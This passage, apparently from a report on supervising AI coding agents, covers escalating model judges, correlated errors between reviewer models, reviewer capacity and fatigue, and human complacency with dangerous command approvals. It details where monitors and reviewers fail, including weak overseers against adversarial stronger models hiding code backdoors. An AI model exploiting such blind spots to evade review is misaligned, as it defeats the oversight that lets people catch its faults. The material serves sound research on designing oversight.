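### Judges that escalate when unsure

A reviewing model's low confidence in its verdict can also be a reason to pass a case on. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a system that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, gives a verdict if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-3.5 and, if its confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

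When GPT-4 was asked how confident it was in its judgments, its answers had an AUROC of 0.55 on one test, barely better than guessing. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge several past choices by one human rater and asked for a verdict, then repeated this with examples from four other raters. They averaged the probabilities from the five runs, so confidence was low when the simulated raters disagreed. This raised the AUROC to 0.72.

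They set the thresholds using about 500 cases that people had already judged. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above the threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If they disagreed on 20 cases out of 200, the observed rate is 10 percent, but the upper limit, at 90 percent confidence, is about 13 percent. That threshold would be acceptable if the target were at most 15 percent disagreement, but not if it were 10 percent.

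When the target was 85 percent agreement with people, the system gave a verdict in 63 percent of cases drawn from real chatbot conversations. It met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5 percent of the verdicts. When GPT-4 alone judged every case, it agreed with people about 78 percent of the time.

The savings depend on how many raters the system simulates. With one, it cost 34 percent less than asking GPT-4 once about every case. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much, though it covered slightly more cases. It also left 37 percent of the cases undecided. At that rate, 74 of the coding agent's changes would be left undecided each week, and the reviewer has time for 40.

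Later systems keep the same basic rule. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses an inexpensive judge that returns only a decision and its probabilities, and sends uncertain cases to a stronger model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and sends the case to a human reviewer only if it is still uncertain. The method guarantees a limit on the error rate among the verdicts it accepts. As with the robots that ask for help, this guarantee holds only on average, so the errors it allows could all be of the same kind.

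### Shared blind spots

If an agent gets 5 percent of its work wrong and the reviewing model misses 17 percent of errors, 0.85 percent of the work (0.05 × 0.17) contains an error that gets through. But if the reviewer misses half of this agent's errors because the two models tend to fail in the same places, 2.5 percent gets through. With 200 changes a week, that is five faulty changes instead of 1.7. A reviewer's miss rate therefore needs to be measured on the kinds of errors made by the agent it reviews, since a test on another model's errors could be far too optimistic.

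Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

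Adding more reviewers therefore helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong. When they were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time, so a company that called in a person only when its models disagreed would miss the other 9 percent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which human raters had disagreed.

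The same thing happens with mathematics problems, which have clearer answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. Even a calculation that allowed for the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The count is small, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent. No system that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. But a code reviewer can also run a test that exposes the fault or pass the change to a person.

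If a company estimates an agent's competence from a model's verdicts, correlated errors distort that estimate too. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. They also underrate more accurate models, because they mark those models' right answers as wrong. The company would then check a weak agent too little and a strong one too much.

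Similarity between the models makes this worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71 percent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

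### Whether a different model helps

The obvious remedy is to choose a reviewer from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

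Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent. Switching to a reviewer with a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the reviewer's error rate lowers it to 6.3 percent.

The measured benefit was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so testing particular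 pairs is better than relying on the supplier's name.

Asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", can reveal some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

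An experiment on finding errors gave more support for mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. But this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

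Because Song planted the errors, they may differ from the ones Claude makes when it writes code, and a model may be worse at spotting its own. The company can run a more relevant test by collecting faults that people have found in the coding agent's changes, then giving the original changes to each candidate reviewer. It should include some faults that only users or random audits revealed, since the faults the reviewer finds by reading are the easier ones.

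### When the reviewer is weaker than the subordinate

A cheap first reviewer will often be weaker than the agent it checks. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger model, with ratings like those used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the stronger player should score about 91 percent, the estimated chance of successful oversight was:

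| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further when the supervised models were stronger. But the stronger model in these games is an opponent trying to win, whereas a coding agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it. Debate's large advantage also suggests that the form of supervision matters a lot.

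A weaker model can still contribute if it knows different things. Goel and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two made different mistakes. Their experiments tested training, not review, but the results are another reason to avoid a reviewer that is just a smaller version of the agent.

A small model can also be a useful supervisor of ordinary agents. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five models that watched agents at work and could step in before a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points for net damage prevented, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 27.5, a difference too small to rank one above the other. These two scored highest and also reasoned the most, writing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (pieces of text) at each check, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. More reasoning may have made up for smaller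 size, but five models are too few to be sure. All the failures came from the three weaker agents in the test, so the result doesn't show that a small model can supervise a much stronger one.

The supervisors also raised false alarms in 16 of 90 checks (18 percent) on successful runs by Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest agent. At that rate, a model screening the coding agent's 190 sound changes would wrongly flag about 34, which would take up most of the reviewer's 40 weekly readings.

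## How much work a supervisor can handle

The estimate that the reviewer can do 40 close readings a week comes from dividing her 20 hours by half an hour per reading. It is right only if work arrives when she is free, she notices everything that needs her attention, and she reads the fortieth change as well as the first. Most research on how far such assumptions fail comes from studies of people who supervise robots and uncrewed aircraft.

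### Fan-out

The number of robots one person can run at once is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. If neglect time is 10 minutes and interaction time is 2, each robot needs 2 minutes of attention in every 12, or a sixth of the person's time, so she can run six:

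fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time)/interaction time = neglect time/interaction time + 1.

The "plus one" is the robot she is attending to while the other five work.

A more competent subordinate usually has a longer neglect time. If the robot could work alone for 20 minutes, fan-out would rise to 11. But a longer neglect time doesn't raise fan-out if interaction time grows just as fast. A coding agent that works for four hours and then submits a change that takes an hour to read has a fan-out of five, while one that works for 50 minutes and submits a change that takes 10 minutes to read has a fan-out of six. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, though it then gets less done.

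Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how many robots people can manage and calculate interaction time from that. If someone can run only four robots with a neglect time of 10 minutes, each interaction must take her 10/3, or about 3.3, minutes, even if she touches the controls for only two minutes. She may spend the rest choosing which robot to help and remembering what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich expect interactions to take longer as she takes on more robots.

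Neglect time also depends on the supervisor, because someone who distrusts a robot returns to it early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run. If the robot can work for 10 minutes but its supervisor comes back after 4, her fan-out is 4/2 + 1 = 3 instead of 6. If she comes back after 15, the robot has been performing badly for 5 minutes. Underestimating and overestimating a robot's competence therefore both reduce the supervisor's capacity.

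### Queues

A fan-out of six also requires the robots to need help one after another, at even intervals. Real requests bunch together. Suppose approval requests reach a reviewer at random, and her reviews average two minutes but vary widely (in the standard model, they follow an exponential distribution). If she is busy for a share ρ of her time, called her utilisation, the average wait before she starts on a request is

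ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time.

At 70 percent utilisation the wait is about 5 minutes, at 90 percent it is 18, and at 95 percent it is 38. Going from 70 to 90 percent takes only six more requests an hour, 27 instead of 21. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would grow in the same proportion.

Above 100 percent of a supervisor's capacity, the queue grows until someone drops requests or stops reading them properly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the dangers of using many agents together. Some security teams are already past this point. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a security company's figures showing that the average team gets 4,484 alerts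 a day and cannot deal with 67 percent of them.

The queue for a fixed group of robots can't grow forever, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests. The cost is idle robots. With the same average times as before (10 minutes of neglect and 2 of interaction), but both varying at random, the results are:

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Robots working, on average | Average wait for attention |
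|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 1.3 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 3.6 | 2.0 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 4.0 | 2.8 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 4.6 | 5.2 minutes |

Perfect timing would keep five of the six robots working. With random timing, even eight robots aren't enough to keep five working, and adding the last two mostly increases waiting.

How much spare time a supervisor needs depends on what happens while a decision waits. A code change can sit for 18 minutes without harm, so its reviewer can be busy nearly all the time, but a drone flying towards an air-defence site can't wait that long. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, give a rule of thumb that people should be busy no more than 70 to 80 percent of the available time.

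### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

The queue formula assumes that the supervisor knows who is waiting. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested what happens when the supervisor may not know this. They had 12 people, most with some piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

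Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule in a table and the second drew it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Drones waited for three reasons. They waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do and 35 seconds while the operator finished with another drone. By far the longest wait, 264 seconds, occurred when a drone needed attention and the operator apparently hadn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell add the time spent in queues and the time spent unnoticed to the fan-out formula:

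fan-out = neglect time/(interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In the earlier example, three minutes of waiting would cut fan-out from six to three. In the busier session, including the waits reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest with the version that fired by itself. The version that suggested changes did badly because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones.

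These percentages are rough. Only three people used each version, and everyone supervised four drones, so the capacities were calculated from the formula, not measured by varying the number of drones. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, which may have included operators who had seen the problem and were thinking about it. Even so, the result suggests that a supervisor of several coding agents may gain more from an alarm when an agent gets stuck than from faster reviews.

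Other experiments have varied the number of vehicles or the amount of automation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared the largest number that people handled acceptably in each:

| Simulated task | Who navigates | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone | The person | 1 |
| Small drone with autopilot | The computer, with the person's approval | 2 |
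| Combat drones (two studies) | The computer, with the person's approval | 4 and 5 |
| Air traffic control | The computer, unless the person objects | 11 |
| Munitions that search for targets | The computer | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | The computer | 12 |

People handled more vehicles when the computer did more, but the tasks also differed in other ways. A missile, for example, flies one way at high speed and leaves little time to intervene. Results within a single task are mixed. One group found that people supervising up to four drones did better when they had to approve the computer's plans than when they could only veto them. Cummings and Mitchell had earlier found that the veto arrangement could improve performance.

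An expert observer usually judged whether performance was "acceptable", which is a low bar. When researchers put a price on fuel, missed targets and delays, they predicted that a supervisor would do best with two to four combat drones and significantly worse with more than about five. Supervisors should therefore be given fewer drones than they can keep going.

The missile study tested the limit more directly by having people supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Cummings and colleagues report that performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast paces. None of these figures applies to coding agents, because their work can usually wait and their output takes much longer to assess than a missile's position.

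### Too little work

Cummings and colleagues describe performance as a hump-shaped curve that peaks at a moderate workload. They adapt the curve from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 finding about arousal. De Greef and Arciszewski warn that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because attention slips and people lose track of the situation.

There is less evidence for the low end of the curve than for the high end. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes a 1996 experiment in which people had three simulated flight tasks. A computer could do one of them, watching the engine instruments. People who were briefly given that task back, at a point triggered by their performance, detected more errors than people for whom it stayed automated throughout. This supports giving people some practice at the task they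 supervise, but it doesn't show that they had too little to do overall, since they were busy with two other tasks.

De Greef and Arciszewski gave 18 students a simulated naval radar screen with 9, 19 or 34 ships and aircraft to identify. The students rated their workload higher when there were more objects, which confirms that the number of objects is a useful measure of load. But a low workload rating is not evidence of poor work. It is plausible that performance falls when load is too low as well as when it is too high, but these results don't show how few changes a week would be too few for the code reviewer. If a very reliable agent left her with almost nothing to read, random audits would be a sensible way to fill the time.

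### Automation that responds to the supervisor's load

Adaptive automation can try to keep a supervisor between these extremes by taking over some of her work when she is overloaded and returning it later. It first has to detect that she is overloaded:

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A missile comes within a set distance | Designers must foresee it, and some operators would have coped anyway |
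| Performance | Slower responses or more errors | Data may be sparse, and the work has already suffered |
| Physiology | Brain waves, heart rate, eye movements | Readings are noisy and differ greatly between people |
| A model of workload | The number of unidentified aircraft | Good models are expensive to build |
| The person's own request | She presses a button | An overloaded person may not get round to it |

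Physiological signals can work well in a laboratory. Cummings and colleagues cite a system that used 43 measurements to classify operators' states with over 85 percent accuracy. But a person working very hard may still be doing the job well, so that taking work away is unnecessary. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore recommend combining several triggers.

They tested such a system with four officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy, who had to identify the ships and aircraft around a simulated vessel and defend it. The computer also made its own assessment of each contact. When its disagreements with the operator increased and the operator responded slowly to its alerts, it treated this as a sign of overload and took over some of the contacts. The operators performed clearly better with this help, though their ratings of workload and trust did not change. But a disagreement can also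 mean that the computer is wrong, so disagreement is a useful trigger only if the computer is good at the task.

*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) tested using drivers' eye movements to decide when control should pass between driver and car. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times. In one condition, the car took over the steering whenever the driver had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In another, the car normally steered itself but handed control to the driver when she looked away, on the theory that this would make her pay attention. The first arrangement kept the car closer to the centre of its lane than manual driving did and produced the lowest workload ratings. The second led to larger maximum errors than the first. Some of the first arrangement's advantage came from the simulated automation steering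 almost perfectly, but the comparison still shows the danger of returning work to someone because she is distracted.

### Switching back and forth

A system that responds quickly to a supervisor's load can move the same task back and forth repeatedly. Suppose a reviewer is busy 85 percent of the time, and low-risk approvals account for 25 of those percentage points. If a model takes over the approvals whenever her load is above 80 percent, it falls to 60. If she gets them back whenever her load is below 80, they return at once, her load rises to 85, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the model should return the approvals only when her load without them is below 55 percent, so that she stays under 80 after they return. The gap between the two thresholds must be at least as large as the load the task adds.

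Cabrall and colleagues also used unequal thresholds. The car took over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, but gave the steering back only after the driver had looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds. A filter stopped blinks and quick glances from resetting the count.

Even slower switching can leave people unsure which tasks are theirs. Montgomery had 17 students control the water levels in two simulated reservoirs while also watching a set of gauges and responding to a signal. A computer could take over the gauges when performance fell. The students sometimes tried to operate the gauges while the computer was running them. They did this on 1.4 percent of screen updates under automation when they made all the switches themselves, 6.1 percent when the computer took the gauges and they took them back, and 9.4 percent when the computer switched in both directions. Handing over the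 gauges was supposed to free the students to control the reservoirs, but their control of the reservoirs did not improve.

A second experiment found two partial remedies. Having the computer signal when it was time to switch, but letting the person do it, reduced these errors. Waiting to switch until performance had kept changing after crossing the threshold improved performance without leaving the gauges automated for long, though people did slightly worse on the secondary tasks.

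A code reviewer who gives up some of her work could pass it to a colleague or a capable model, or let it through unread, which would no longer match supervision to competence. Conklin and colleagues propose something in between for submarine crews who monitor cyber-security alerts. Their system would estimate the crew's load from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships, and show fewer low-value alerts when load is high. A separate estimate of the risk of attack would lower the threshold for showing an alert when outside connections are active. The system would keep every hidden alert for later audit and still send people some alerts to review at regular intervals. Nobody has yet tested whether the vessel's data predict how well its crew review alerts.

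Software companies can slow the agent down, a simpler option that submarines lack. If the company limits how many unreviewed changes the agent may have open at once, a busy week delays some work but doesn't reduce the checking.

### Models of a tiring reviewer

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for fatigue, whereas queueing and fan-out models assume the supervisor performs equally well all day. Its system, FALCON, decides whether a model or a human expert should classify each image in a sequence, based partly on how many images the expert has already classified.

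The expert's accuracy follows a curve with two parts. It first rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped path to a minimum. With *n* cases completed, the falling part is

minimum + (peak − minimum)/(1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*))),

where *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. With one of their sets of parameters and a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90 percent and peaks at about 100 percent after 10 cases. It is still 98 percent after 50, but falls to 85 percent after 75 and 72 percent after 100.

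Sending the expert a case now therefore makes her less accurate later. Suppose she has done 75 cases and will get another 20 before the session ends. An extra case now makes her slightly less accurate on each of those 20. These losses add up to the difference between her accuracy after 75 cases and after 95, or about 0.11 correct answers. The extra case is worth sending only if she is at least 11 percentage points more likely than the model to get it right. Early in the session, a much smaller advantage might have been enough.

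FALCON learns these trade-offs by trial and error in simulation. Training rewards accuracy and penalises letting the expert's share of cases go outside a chosen range. On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that ignore fatigue, at every level of human involvement tested. It also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue curves were not used in training.

All the experts were simulated, and fatigue was built into the simulation, which favours a method designed around fatigue. An expert's chance of error depended only on how many cases they had done, so a tired expert was as likely to misread an easy image as a hard one. Experts also never recovered during a session. The results show that a system can make good use of a fatigue curve if real people have one like this, but a company would still need to measure its own reviewers' curves.

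*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies a simpler curve to coding agents. The study uses 125 possible agent actions, such as deleting files or deploying software, chosen to include many difficult cases. A language model scores each action's risk, and actions above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the rate reaches that floor at the 65th review.

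Escalating too little lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, and escalating too much tires the reviewer. The best share to escalate was below 100 percent at every capacity:

| Capacity (reviews) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
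| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. If the reviewer never tired, escalating every action would be best. The percentages also depend on an unusually difficult set of actions, labelled by one person, and on a reviewer who makes no mistakes when fresh, so they can't be used to decide what share of actions a real company should escalate.

The result also depends on the order of the reviews. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20 percent of the dangerous actions she sees, while an action that nobody reviews always gets through. If she reviewed the riskiest 64 percent first and then the rest, she would catch everything she catches under the best policy, plus a fifth of the dangerous actions among the rest. Escalating everything does worse only because harmless actions tire her before some of the dangerous ones arrive. She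 can't change the order when an agent stops for approval at each step, but she can when she reviews a week's code changes together, so she should read the riskiest ones first.

The model also doesn't account for rest. The code reviewer reads about eight changes a day and goes home each evening, so she might never reach a limit of 25. Someone who approves hundreds of commands a day could pass it in a morning, and their attention may also fall because nearly all the commands are harmless.

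### What workers report

Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that supervising AI is tiring. The consultancy BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, and *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) links mental fatigue from AI to more errors, decision overload and a greater intention to quit. Of the workers who used AI, 14 percent reported this fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Those most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents, but using AI to replace routine tasks could reduce the fatigue.

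The wording of the question is a bigger concern than chance, which is a minor one given the large sample. Respondents reported whether they had ever had mental fatigue resulting from excessive use of, interaction with or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Someone who felt this once counts the same as someone who feels it daily. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether AI was the cause, and the question doesn't separate checking an agent's work from writing prompts.

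The survey also covered only one point in time, so it can't establish what causes what. People with the most demanding jobs may be more likely to take on several agents, and they might be just as tired without them. Tired people may also remember more of their mistakes. BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI, though it is hard to say which way that would bias the results.

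The survey shows that a noticeable minority of workers report the problem and that people who oversee several agents are a good group to study. To find out how many agents is too many, an employer could randomly assign reviewers different numbers of agents, plant known faults in the work, and compare how many the reviewers catch in the first and last hours of the day.

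## Why people check reliable systems less well

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can do a poor job of checking a system that hardly ever fails. In experiments, people often catch a smaller share of failures when a system is very reliable, or just very steady. Most of the calculations so far assumed that the reviewer catches 80 percent of faults, whatever the agent's fault rate. If her catch rate fell to 30 percent on routine changes, 100 close readings would find 0.6 faults instead of 1.6.

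### The first experiments

Most later work on complacency starts from an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a drifting cursor on its target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

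After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people using automation whose reliability kept changing. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well, regardless of the automation's reliability.

This experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, so it doesn't establish that people check a more reliable system less well than a less reliable one. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tested that more directly in 2012. They gave 52 engineering students a similar simulation with an alarm that missed between 1 and 5 of every 16 malfunctions, and 13 others had no alarm. Each student met 48 malfunctions in half an hour:

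| Alarm reliability | Malfunctions the alarm missed | Share of those the student caught | Malfunctions both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 15 | 75% | 3.8 |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 3.5 |
| 88% | 6 | 58% | 2.5 |
| 94% | 3 | 51% | 1.5 |

The students' catch rate fell steadily as the alarm improved, though the differences could be due to chance. The best alarm missed only 39 malfunctions in total across the 13 students who used it. The last column matters at least as much as the third. Students with the best alarm caught a smaller share of the malfunctions it missed, but it missed so few that fewer got past both student and alarm. Every group with an alarm also detected more malfunctions overall than the group without one.

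The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran a much larger test with Claude Code and published it in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were joining a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests to run commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation focused on their response to this request.

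They refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, the classifier that can approve requests in the user's place, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also give the overlap between the two:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

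Asking the tester as well as the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it late may include more people who click through requests quickly.

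There are other reasons not to take 13.6 percent as the catch rate of working developers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not protecting their own code, so a mistake did them no harm. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which is enough to estimate an average but not to tell whether a few careful people made most of the catches. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. Still, the sample is large enough that chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so subtlety is unlikely to explain most of the misses.

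Users refuse only 3 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes before starting work, so they are willing to disagree with the agent. Plans arrive less often, take longer to read and concern what to build, which users have opinions about.

The two rates don't measure how carefully people read, though. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse far fewer than 3 percent of commands. Many rejected plans may be safe but not what the user wanted. Reading the plan may even make people less careful later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show accurately what the agent would do.

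### Rare faults are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they have nothing else to do. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did.

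Researchers later tested whether people had really failed to see the targets they missed. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. Participants had apparently got used to answering "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Rarity also affects experts doing real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known outcomes into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, compared with 12 percent in a test set where half of the images showed cancer.

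One reason is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they call something a target, and this can be reasonable. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each change looks. Sound changes average 0 on this scale and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. To make as few mistakes as possible when a share *p* of changes is faulty, she should flag a change if its score exceeds

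1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

If half the changes are faulty, the threshold is 1, and she catches 84 percent of the faults. If 1 percent are faulty, the threshold rises to 3.3, and she catches only 10 percent. She is just as good at telling faulty changes from sound ones, but so few are faulty that most moderately suspicious changes are sound.

That higher threshold is right only if a missed fault and a false alarm do equal harm. If a missed fault does 99 times as much harm, the best threshold at a 1 percent fault rate goes back to 1. A reviewer used to approving nearly everything may be using the higher threshold even when a missed fault would do far more harm than a false alarm.

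### Attention moves to other tasks

People in the 1993 experiment did well when watching for malfunctions was their only task. The rare-target effect can't explain this, so having other tasks evidently mattered. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, and notes that the shift may be rational when the automation is reliable.

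Eye-tracking data from the alarm study support this. Onnasch and colleagues found that students with the two most reliable alarms spent less time looking at the gauges and more time on the cursor they had to control by hand. These students underestimated how reliable their alarms were, rating the 94 percent alarm at 87 percent and the 88 percent alarm at 80 percent. So a supervisor can underestimate a system's competence and still check it less when other work is pressing.

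Making the automated task easier to see may not be enough to restore people's attention to it. Merritt and colleagues cite two studies that moved the task to the centre of the screen, and complacency persisted in both. A code reviewer could also have a change open in front of her while thinking about the feature she has to finish by Friday. If competing work is the main cause, uninterrupted time for review should help more than a better display.

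### Careful checking stops paying

Reading closely takes more effort than skimming, and the reviewer seldom has anything to show for it when the agent is nearly always right. Let *k* be what the extra effort is worth to her, *p* the fault rate and *d* her catch rate when she reads closely. If skimming finds nothing, a bonus for each fault found makes close reading worthwhile only if it is at least

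*k*/(*p* × *d*).

Suppose she would need $10 to make the extra effort worthwhile, and she catches 80 percent of faults. At the 2 percent fault rate of routine changes, the bonus must be at least 10/(0.02 × 0.8) = $625. If the agent improves until only 0.2 percent of changes are faulty, a tenfold drop, the minimum bonus rises tenfold to $6,250.

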